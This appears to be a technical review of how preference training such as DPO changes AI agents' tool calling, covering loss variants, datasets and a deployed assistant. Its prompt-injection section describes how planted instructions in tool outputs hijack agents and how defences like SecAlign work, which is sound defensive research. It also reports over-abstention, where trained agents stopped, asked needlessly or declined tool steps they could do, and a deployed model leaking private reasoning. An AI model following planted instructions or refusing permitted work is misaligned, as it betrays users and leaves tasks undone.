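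Who wrote the chosen responses probably matters too. In UltraFeedback, other language models wrote them, so the supervised term pulls the model towards their style and mistakes. When an agent wrote its own chosen responses, the term mostly pulls it back towards what it already does.

The best published comparison with tools is by Chen and Yuille, whose smallest agent did much worse without the supervised term. Their chosen responses were expert actions. If a dataset's chosen responses are mostly prose, the same term could cause over-abstention, as supervised training on prose did in two of the models that Nawal and colleagues tested.

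### Keeping the pair's total probability

N-DPO, which Im and colleagues propose, penalises changes in the combined probability of the two responses being compared. Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 0.4 and B and C 0.3 each, and the dataset prefers B to A. DPO could move A to 0.1 and B to 0.2, leaving 0.7 for C, a response that nobody compared. The combined probability of A and B would drop from 0.7 to 0.3, and N-DPO would add a penalty of 0.72 times λ. Moving A to 0.1 and B to 0.6 would keep the total at 0.7 and add no penalty.

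Real responses are too long for this to work directly, so N-DPO replaces each probability with its geometric average per token. That makes the penalty weak for short calls. If two 20-token calls each lose 5 nats of log-probability, each becomes about 150 times less likely. But the loss is only 0.25 nats per token, so the penalty is about 0.006 even at the largest λ that Im and colleagues tried (0.1).

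N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for all three models, but the penalty may not account for most of the improvement, because N-DPO also normalises the DPO loss itself for length. When Im and colleagues removed only the penalty, the chat scores dropped by 0.7 to 1.9 points. The N-DPO scores in that comparison differ from those in the main results (29.4 and 25.0 for Llama, for example), so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement over DPO comes from each change.

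Their measurements of single tokens are more relevant to agents. After DPO, most tokens in Llama's responses changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the token that fell furthest in each response typically lost around 10 nats. A small average change can therefore hide one token losing nearly all its probability. In OLMo, the tokens with large falls included the marker that ends a response, so training can lower the probability of control markers as well as words. N-DPO reduced the extreme falls for Llama and OLMo but made them larger for Mistral, where the average outlier went from −4.1 to −6.0 nats. Im and colleagues did not test tool calling or report what happened to any marker that opens a call.

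### Ensembles, token weights and a cap on the margin

PEPO, the ensemble method of Barla and colleagues, combines several separately trained adapters to generate text. It gives each possible token or response the lowest probability that any adapter assigns to it, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The full formula also corrects for differences in scale between the adapters. Applying the rule to whole responses means drawing a response from one adapter and accepting it more often if the others also give it a high probability. This gave the best win rate but was slow, so the large tests applied the rule token by token.

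In those tests, PEPO's responses at its best epoch beat those of the starting model 76.1% of the time for Llama and 87.2% for Mistral. DPO with a supervised term reached 69.7% and 72.4% at its best epoch. Unlike DPO, PEPO also kept its win rate in later epochs if it had enough adapters, which meant two or three depending on the model. Larger ensembles did worse on two of the models because each adapter had fewer pairs to train on. Splitting 161 pairs three ways would leave about 54 for each adapter. PEPO also has to run every adapter whenever it generates text, and it does not produce a single model that a developer can train further.

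Barla and colleagues expect PEPO's lead to shrink when the reference model itself generated the pairs, as in many agent datasets. Their language-model tests used only chat. With tools, because PEPO takes the lowest probability across adapters, one adapter that has lost tool calling can suppress calls for the whole ensemble. Suppose three adapters give a needed call probabilities of 90%, 90% and 5%, and otherwise answer in prose. The lowest values are 5% for the call and 10% for the prose, so after rescaling the call has a probability of 33%. A plain average would give it 62%.

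GAW-PO, from Dutulescu and colleagues, keeps the chosen response at full weight and weakens the push against tokens in the rejected one. For each rejected token, it compares the weight change that would make the token more likely with the change that would make chosen responses more likely. The more closely these agree, the higher the token's alignment score s and the lower its weight:

w = σ( −s / largest |s| in the response )

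This formula keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73, and the weights averaged 0.489 in the paper's data. GAW-PO therefore redistributes the push against the rejected response and also roughly halves it.

Much of GAW-PO's benefit comes from roughly halving the weight of rejected tokens. At a beta of 0.002, where DPO lost almost all its performance, GAW-PO averaged 47.8 over the eleven benchmarks, and giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489 still averaged 45.7. Choosing which tokens to down-weight mattered most on one coding test, where GAW-PO scored 75.4 and equal weights scored 62.4. Tool calls, like code, have to follow an exact format, so agents could plausibly benefit in a similar way. At the usual beta of 0.1, GAW-PO averaged 42.0 and DPO 41.0, but GAW-PO was trained with five times the learning rate, so the change to the loss may not explain the difference.

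Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run. At the same rate, 161 pairs would take about three minutes, although an agent's long prompts would add to that. Dutulescu and colleagues did not test tool calling. If both responses in a pair open with the same tool-call marker, GAW-PO should make calls more likely, because it raises the marker's probability in the chosen response more strongly than it lowers it in the rejected one. If calls appear only in rejected responses, the marker would bear little resemblance to anything in the chosen ones, so it would probably keep most of its penalty.

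BDM-DPO, which Huang and colleagues designed to reduce confident factual errors, stops training on a pair once its reward margin reaches a cap. The cap is 3.8 when the reference model is certain of its answer and shrinks as the model becomes less certain:

M = 3.8 · exp( −entropy of the reference model / log of the vocabulary size )

The benefit appeared only in long runs. After one pass, the model trained with the cap gave 1,591 confident wrong answers, compared with 1,630 under DPO. After eight passes it gave 1,559, 35% fewer than the 2,409 under DPO. After ten passes its accuracy was still 47.6%, while DPO's had fallen to 42.9%. Stopping DPO after its first pass would also have kept accuracy at 47.6%, so the cap mainly protects a developer who trains for too long. Even with the cap, calibration error rose from 0.279 to 0.363.

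For an agent, a cap of 3.8 may be too loose, because at a beta of 0.1 it allows a gap of 38 nats. In the earlier illustration, where a tenth of the gap becomes a general shift against tool calls, the probability of a call would fall from 95% to 30%. At a beta of 0.5, the same cap allows 7.6 nats, and the probability would fall only to 90%. A developer would do better to choose the cap in nats and multiply it by beta. Even a tight cap does not guarantee protection against over-optimisation, since SLiC stops at a margin of 1 and over-optimised about as much as DPO in the summarisation experiments. Huang and colleagues tested factual questions and reasoning but not tool use.

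### A deployed assistant that calls tools

Giga published its own account of a deployed system that talks to customers and calls tools. The system's model, GLM-5.2, had started writing its private reasoning into replies in about 1% of conversations. For example, a customer who asked to speak to a person might first read that policy required the assistant to try to resolve the issue. Giga built pairs in which the chosen response was a clean reply and the rejected one was usually the same reply preceded by leaked reasoning. It then trained an adapter using DPO with a beta of 0.1 and an equally weighted supervised term.

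Giga then replayed 44,986 assistant turns from real conversations. The original model leaked reasoning in 111 of them and the trained model in none. Allowing for chance, this suggests that the trained model's leak rate is below about 0.01%, compared with 0.25% for the original. Of the replayed turns, 88% came from conversations outside the training set.

During training, the chosen responses stayed within about 1 nat of their original log-probability, while the rejected ones fell by about 87 nats. That gap is more than twice the largest plausible gap in Tang's failed run. An agent can therefore still work despite a very large gap, at least when the chosen and rejected responses differ mainly in one unwanted passage.

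Giga did test tool calls. It compared each replayed turn with what the assistant had done in the live conversation:

| Measure on the replayed turns | Original model | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Same action (speaking, or calling a particular tool) | 94.2% | 92.0% |
| Same set of tools | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Judged substantively worse than the live reply | 4.6% | 5.9% |

The company considers differences of this size unsurprising in a fine-tuned model. The comparison favours the original model, because that model produced the live replies. But with so many turns, the differences are too large to be due to chance. The table also does not show whether the trained model made fewer calls or different ones. If a fifth of the turns needed a tool and the whole 1.2-point drop in matching tools came from skipped calls, the share of needed calls that the model made would have fallen by 6 points. In other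 checks, however, the trained model took the same action as the original on ordinary held-out turns and did no worse in 1,098 simulated conversations.

Giga reports no run without the supervised term, so that term may not have kept the tool calls intact. The preference pairs offered protection, because Giga made sure that the chosen response called a tool whenever the rejected one did.

A second change to the loss may also have helped. Giga halved the weight of the tokens in the longer response that lay beyond the length of the shorter one, to stop the model from simply learning to be brief. In the rejected response, the leak came first and the repeated reply with its tool call came last, so the halving fell on the call. If the leak was 40 tokens long and the reply with its call 20, the first 20 tokens of the leak kept their full weight and everything after them, including the whole call,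 had half. This correction would then have weakened DPO's push against the call.

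## Tests of changes to the preference data

A new loss function can limit how far training moves a model, but it cannot supply information missing from the preference pairs. If a tool call is always the rejected response, a policy of never calling a tool ranks every pair correctly. Models trained on datasets that also include pairs where the call is preferred have mostly kept their ordinary tool calling, with some declines in smaller models and on stricter measures. Results also depend on who writes the responses. The effect of dataset size is much less clear, because the available experiments change it together with the variety of the pairs or the length of training.

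### A shortcut and the pairs that close it

Suppose a developer wants an airline's agent to stop inventing flight numbers, and collects 500 correctly labelled pairs in which the rejected response is an unwarranted tool call. The model can fit these pairs by learning when a call is unwarranted, or by making all calls less likely, which doesn't require reading the list of tools. Both solutions would fit another 5,000 pairs of the same kind equally well.

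The constructed example below uses four pairs to remove this shortcut. The agent's flight-status tool requires a flight number. The prompts differ only in whether the tool is listed and whether the customer gives the number.

| Flight-status tool | Customer's question | Chosen response | Rejected response | Simple rule that fails on this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | Is flight BA117 on time? | Call the tool with BA117 | Say that it can't check flights | Never call a tool |
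| Listed | Is my flight on time? | Ask for the flight number | Call the tool with an invented number | Call whenever the tool is listed |
| Removed | Is flight BA117 on time? | Say that it can't check flights | Call the missing tool | Call whenever the request is complete |
| Removed | Is my flight on time? | Say that it can't check flights | Ask for the flight number | Ask whenever a detail is missing |

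Without the top row, a model could rank the other three pairs correctly by always ranking refusals above questions and questions above calls. The top row rules this out because, for the user's question about BA117, the call is preferred to the refusal when the tool is listed and rejected when the tool is missing, so the model has to use the tool list. Less similar prompts would allow other shortcuts. If calls were preferred only in prompts about weather and rejected only in prompts about flights, the model could learn to avoid calls about flights.

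A model could still rank all four pairs correctly without ever making a call, by asking for the flight number whenever the tool is listed and declining otherwise. The top row only requires it to rank the call above the refusal, so it could rank a needless question above both. A fifth pair fixes this by repeating the top row with a different rejected response, which asks for the flight number the customer has already given. A rule must then use both the tool list and the details in the request to rank all five pairs correctly.

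The fifth pair also adds a second chosen response that begins with the marker that opens a tool call. In the original pairs, the marker begins two rejected responses but only one chosen response. With the fifth pair included, the pushes to raise and lower the marker's probability would roughly cancel at the start of training if the model represented all the prompts alike.

None of these pairs includes an answer from memory, so a model that always preferred such answers would still fit them all. The correct response to a prompt may be to call a tool, ask, decline or answer from memory, and the other three are then mistakes, so covering every mistake takes twelve types of pair. Even then, a model may lose some skill. *The Reasoning Trap* used pairs of both kinds, and its model's task reward still fell by about a quarter. Tang's experience with pair filtering and the planning prompt suggests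 that the labels must also be correct and that the training prompts must match those in use.

### When2Call: calling, asking and declining

Ross and colleagues built a similar but much larger dataset. They started from existing collections of requests paired with correct tool calls, and used the language model Mixtral 8x22B to filter out requests that a model could answer without a tool. They turned each remaining request into up to three questions. One was the original, for which the call is correct. Another left out a required detail, so the model should ask for it. The third was a related question that the tool could not answer, so the model should say so. Mixtral also wrote the wrong responses, so every question had four options: a direct answer, a tool call, a follow-up question and a statement that the model cannot answer.

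The supervised training set had 2,000 examples for each of the three correct behaviours. The preference set had 4,500 questions for which a tool call was correct and 3,000 for each of the other two behaviours. Ross and colleagues chose this mix to avoid making the model too cautious. They drew each rejected response at random from the wrong options, so a call is the preferred response in 4,500 pairs and the rejected response in about 2,000.

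They combined this set with an equal number of pairs in which both responses contained tool calls. The rejected response lacked a required parameter, had a wrong value, or omitted one of several necessary calls. These pairs teach the model to write calls correctly but have little direct effect on whether it makes one.

The experiments used two Nvidia models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The baseline version of each was trained with supervision on ordinary tool-calling data. A second version added the When2Call examples to that data, and a third trained the baseline further on the When2Call pairs using reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO, an abbreviation shared with two other methods). This method is related to DPO but not identical to it, so the results do not test DPO directly.

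| Measure | 8B: baseline | 8B: supervised | 8B: preference | 4B: baseline | 4B: supervised | 4B: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses a call when no tools are provided | 19% | 7.0% | 1.2% | 16% | 4.3% | 1.9% |
| Makes no call when the tools are irrelevant | 36.3% | 61.0% | 78.1% | 41.1% | 67.5% | 77.4% |
| Makes a correct call on ordinary requests | 62.2% | 57.5% | 62.5% | 57.9% | 51.7% | 54.0% |
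| Chooses the call on When2Call questions that need one | 97.4% | 88.3% | 76.6% | – | – | – |

The middle two rows come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test in which the model writes its own calls. On it, models given preference training did better than those given supervised training at both abstaining and calling. The larger model's score on ordinary calls did not fall after preference training, while the smaller model's fell by 3.9 percentage points.

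The results in the bottom row are much less encouraging. Out of 1,295 questions that needed a call, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the call for 1,261 before preference training and 992 after it. Responses claiming inability to answer rose from seven to 138. This over-abstention occurred even though calls were the preferred response in the training pairs more than twice as often as they were the rejected one.

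The size of that drop is doubtful. Ross and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to four prepared responses, rather than having it write its own. Mixtral had written the non-call responses in both the training and test sets, so training could make those responses more likely by teaching the model their wording.

The leaderboard scores support the same conclusion, since the When2Call test reuses requests from the leaderboard. If the trained model made only 77% of the needed calls there, about 82% of its calls, compared with 64% at baseline, would have to be correct for it to score 62.5%. Training on pairs of correct and faulty calls could have improved accuracy, but probably not by that much. Ross and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo classify freely written responses to 300 questions, and the preference-trained model did considerably better than on the multiple-choice version.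 They report only an overall score for that check, so the share of needed calls the model made when writing freely is unknown.

The comparison between supervised and preference training does not isolate the value of rejected responses either, because the preference set had more questions, a higher share of calls and the extra pairs with faulty calls.

Ross and colleagues also tried a cruder dataset for the smaller model. They attached random, unrelated tools to ordinary instructions, so that the correct response never used them. Supervised training on this mix improved the When2Call score, but the model then called tools too rarely. Other models can have the same problem despite a high abstention score. Among the open models they tested, xLAM 7B was best at ignoring irrelevant tools (79.8%), but it chose only 58% of the needed calls.

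### Pairs of whole conversations

A single response shows the model that it should ask for a missing detail, but not that it should call the tool once the user answers. *DiaTool-DPO* therefore pairs whole conversations that begin with the same request and list of tools. In the chosen conversation, for example, the assistant asks for the missing details, receives them, calls the tool and reports the result. In the rejected one, it calls the tool immediately with invented details. The loss covers only the assistant's turns, since the user's replies differ between the two conversations.

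The 16,794 pairs strongly favour tool use. In 5,303 of them, only the chosen conversation contains a call, because the assistant in the rejected one declines a request that the tools can handle. In another 1,129, only the rejected conversation contains a call, because no suitable tool exists. In the rest, both conversations contain calls, and they differ in whether the assistant asks too many questions or too few.

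The developers trained three models for one pass with a beta of 0.5. The call score below is the share of cases where the model chose the correct tool and arguments.

| Model | Call score, before and after | Asks for missing details | Declines when no tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.843 to 0.857 | 0.639 to 0.917 | 0.826 to 0.913 |
| Proprietary 8B | 0.900 to 0.886 | 0.694 to 0.833 | 0.913 to 0.826 |
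| Proprietary 3.1B | 0.771 to 0.743 | 0.750 to 0.833 | 0.826 to 0.826 |

Call accuracy barely changed. The scores are consistent with a test of about 70 calls, so each model's score changed by only one or two calls. Supervised training on only the chosen conversations from the DPO data cut Llama's call score to 0.457. The rejected conversations, in which the assistant asked needless questions or declined, evidently helped protect tool calling. Each result comes from a single run, but a fall from about 59 correct calls to 32 is too large to dismiss as chance.

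The protection depended on the training settings. Call accuracy rose as the developers increased beta from 0.1 to 0.5. At lower values, the model asked and declined too often and lost some of its earlier ability to call tools. The developers also varied a fixed amount that their loss subtracts from the reward margin, which keeps each pair's effect on training strong for longer. Larger amounts reduced call accuracy. Lowering beta and subtracting a larger amount both encourage a larger log-ratio gap, so the results fit the theory that the damage grows with the gap. They also show that a low beta can reduce call accuracy even when the dataset favours calls by almost five to one.

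### Who writes the chosen response

A correct response can be a poor training target if the model would never have worded it that way. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of teaching a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model to refuse unsafe requests. In both, the rejected response came from the model after supervised fine-tuning. The chosen response was either a refusal from a collection written by people or one that the same model produced when given a system prompt to refuse.

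The human-written refusals raised the overall refusal rate and caused what Li and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting. The self-generated refusals taught the model to refuse unsafe requests without these side effects. The report gives no figures, so the comparison suggests which refusals work better but not by how much. It also covers only refusals in chat, not tool calls.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the low probability that the model gave to the human wording. As a rough illustration, if the reference model gives each token of a 20-token refusal a probability of 5%, training can raise the log-probability of the whole refusal by up to about 60 nats, compared with about 7 nats at 70% per token. The model can therefore greatly reduce its loss on the human-written pairs by learning how the refusals are phrased, without learning when to refuse.

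The paper's printed example suggests another possible cause. The human-written refusal apologises for being unable to answer "this question" and invites another one, so it would fit any prompt, whereas the self-generated refusal names the unsafe request. Raising the probability of a generic refusal on one prompt could easily raise it on others. The comparison does not separate this effect from that of unfamiliar wording, but both are good reasons not to use one stock sentence as the chosen response whenever an agent lacks a tool.

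### A defence that taught models to ignore their users

Work on prompt injection provides stronger evidence about tool use. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, e-mail or other text that an agent reads. SecAlign, an earlier defence, uses DPO on prompts that contain a planted instruction. The chosen response carries out the user's request, and the rejected response follows the planted instruction.

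Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that this defence severely damaged larger agents. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who steered tool-call rates.) They trained Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign and tested it without attacks on AgentDojo, a set of tool-using tasks. The share of tasks completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The score on MMLU, the test of broad knowledge, fell by only half a point, so a developer who checked knowledge alone would have missed the damage.

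The model stopped calling tools because SecAlign always placed the planted instruction at the end of the data, which taught the model to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after the instructions in the system message. When the user asked the agent to read "landlord-notices.txt" and adjust a rent payment, a model trained with planted instructions only at the end returned an empty response. A model trained with planted instructions in varied positions called the file-reading tool.

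Chen and colleagues made two changes. They moved about half of the planted instructions to the beginning of the data, and they had the original model write both responses in each pair, where SecAlign had used responses from text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model. The model wrote the chosen response from the clean prompt and the rejected one from the planted instruction alone, so it did not have to be secure already. Their results give the share of AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack under each combination:

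| Author of both responses | Instruction always at the end | Position varied |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 6.2% | 15.5% |
| The original model | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5 | – | 57.7% |

Either change alone left the agent almost useless, so a developer who tested them one at a time might have discarded both. The GPT-5 result suggests that a stronger model is not necessarily a better source of training data. The model trained on GPT-5's responses was also easier to attack: planted instructions succeeded in 7.7% of AgentDojo attacks, compared with 1.9% when the original model wrote the responses. Since the same model wrote both responses in each pair, the experiment does not show whether the wording of the chosen response, the rejected one or both made the difference.

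The score of 84.5% is well above the 59.8% from before any defence, but this improvement was specific to Llama 3.3 70B. That model had often failed to produce an executable call or had repeated calls in a loop. The new training removed both problems, but Chen and colleagues could not establish why. In three other models, the defence lowered the score by 1.0 to 2.1 points, or one or two tasks out of 97. These results are better evidence of the method's usual effect on the score.

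### Tool tasks that still go unfinished

*RAISED*, a later study by Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), applied the improved defence to two newer models, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron, and found that only Gemma's scores fell substantially. They trained on 5,008 pairs for one pass with a beta of 0.1, and repeated the training with three random seeds. Gemma's average score on AgentDojo without attacks fell from 84.5% to 77.3%. On AgentDyn, where tool outputs more often contain instructions that the agent should follow, it fell from 61.7% to 45.6%. Nemotron's scores changed by less than three points.

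Gemma still used tools in general, since its average score rose on four of five other tool-use tests and fell by one point on the fifth. The difficulty arose when a tool's output contained instructions for the next step. In one task, the user wanted a new password and a tool sent a verification code to an inbox that the agent could read. The original model fetched the code and changed the password. A defended model stopped and asked the user for the code, despite instructions to complete the task without help. This is over-abstention because the agent had a tool for the step it skipped.

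Dhouib and colleagues list seven such tasks for Gemma and four for Nemotron. The improved defence left four of Gemma's tasks and two of Nemotron's unfinished. The researchers selected or designed these tasks to illustrate the problem, so the counts do not measure how common it is. In some of the failures, the model took a wrong action rather than skipping one. For example, Nemotron published a restaurant menu to the wrong target after an error message had given the right one.

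Their explanation resembles the never-call shortcut. The pairs consistently penalise following directions found in outside text and rarely reward following legitimate ones. A model can fit them by treating tool outputs as information and never acting on their guidance. Varying the position of the planted instruction doesn't help, because the agent should still always ignore it. The dataset would also need pairs in which the chosen response correctly follows a tool's guidance and the rejected one stops to ask the user.

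RAISED, their own method, adds tasks of this kind but drops preference pairs. The original model invents tool-using tasks, solves them and writes attacks to plant in the tool outputs. A copy then learns to reproduce the original model's next-token probabilities, with and without the attacks. Gemma kept 83.5% on AgentDojo and 60.0% on AgentDyn, and attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time on both. Dhouib and colleagues ran separate tests that held either the data or the objective fixed, and found that both contributed. Better data may therefore not recover everything an agent loses through DPO, although this conclusion comes from the developers of a competing method.

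### Size, variety and repetition

Advice to "use more data" combines several changes, because these quantities are tied together:

number of updates = number of pairs × number of passes / batch size

Training for 100 updates of eight pairs each makes five passes over a dataset of 161 pairs but only one over a dataset of 800, so the larger dataset removes the repetition. Keeping five passes over the larger dataset would take 500 updates, which gives the weights more time to move. A larger dataset can therefore make training gentler or harsher, depending on what else the developer changes.

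Dhouib and colleagues measured how far DPO moved a model from the original on ordinary questions without tools. After training on about 5,000 examples, the KL divergence from the original model to the DPO-trained one was 0.029 nats per token. With about 10,000 examples and twice as many updates, it was 0.037. More data did not keep the model closer to the original, though this measurement does not show whether the model lost any tool calls.

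Fewer passes reduce repetition, but they also shorten training unless the developer adds pairs. The factual-question experiment by Huang and colleagues changed repetition and training length together, so it does not show which of them lowered accuracy.

The variety of the pairs determines which shortcuts fit the data. The shortcut "never call a tool" fits 5,000 pairs in which the call is always rejected, but it doesn't fit five pairs about flights if a correct call is preferred in any of them. A developer with 161 pairs would probably gain more from adding 40 that cover a missing situation than from adding 400 of a kind already present.

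*DiaTool-DPO* comes closest to testing how the amount of preference data affects tool calling. The developers trained Llama on 8,357 easier pairs, on 8,437 harder ones, and on both sets together. The call score was 0.871 with either set alone and 0.857 with both, a difference of about one test item. The effect on asking for missing details is unclear because the paper gives the combined set's score as 0.917 in one table and 0.778, the same as for each set alone, in another. Even without that discrepancy, the comparison could not have isolated the effect of size, because the combined set also involved twice as many updates and a wider range of conversations.

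None of the agent experiments described here isolates dataset size. That would require random subsets of one pool, all with the same mix of situations. A developer could train on subsets of 160, 640 and 2,560 pairs for 320 updates of eight pairs each, which takes 16, four and one passes respectively. In a second set of runs, the developer could train on each subset for a single pass. If repetition causes the loss of needed calls, the model trained on the smallest subset should lose the most calls in the first set of runs. If the number of updates causes it, the three models should lose about equally in the first set, and the model trained on the largest subset should lose the most in the second.
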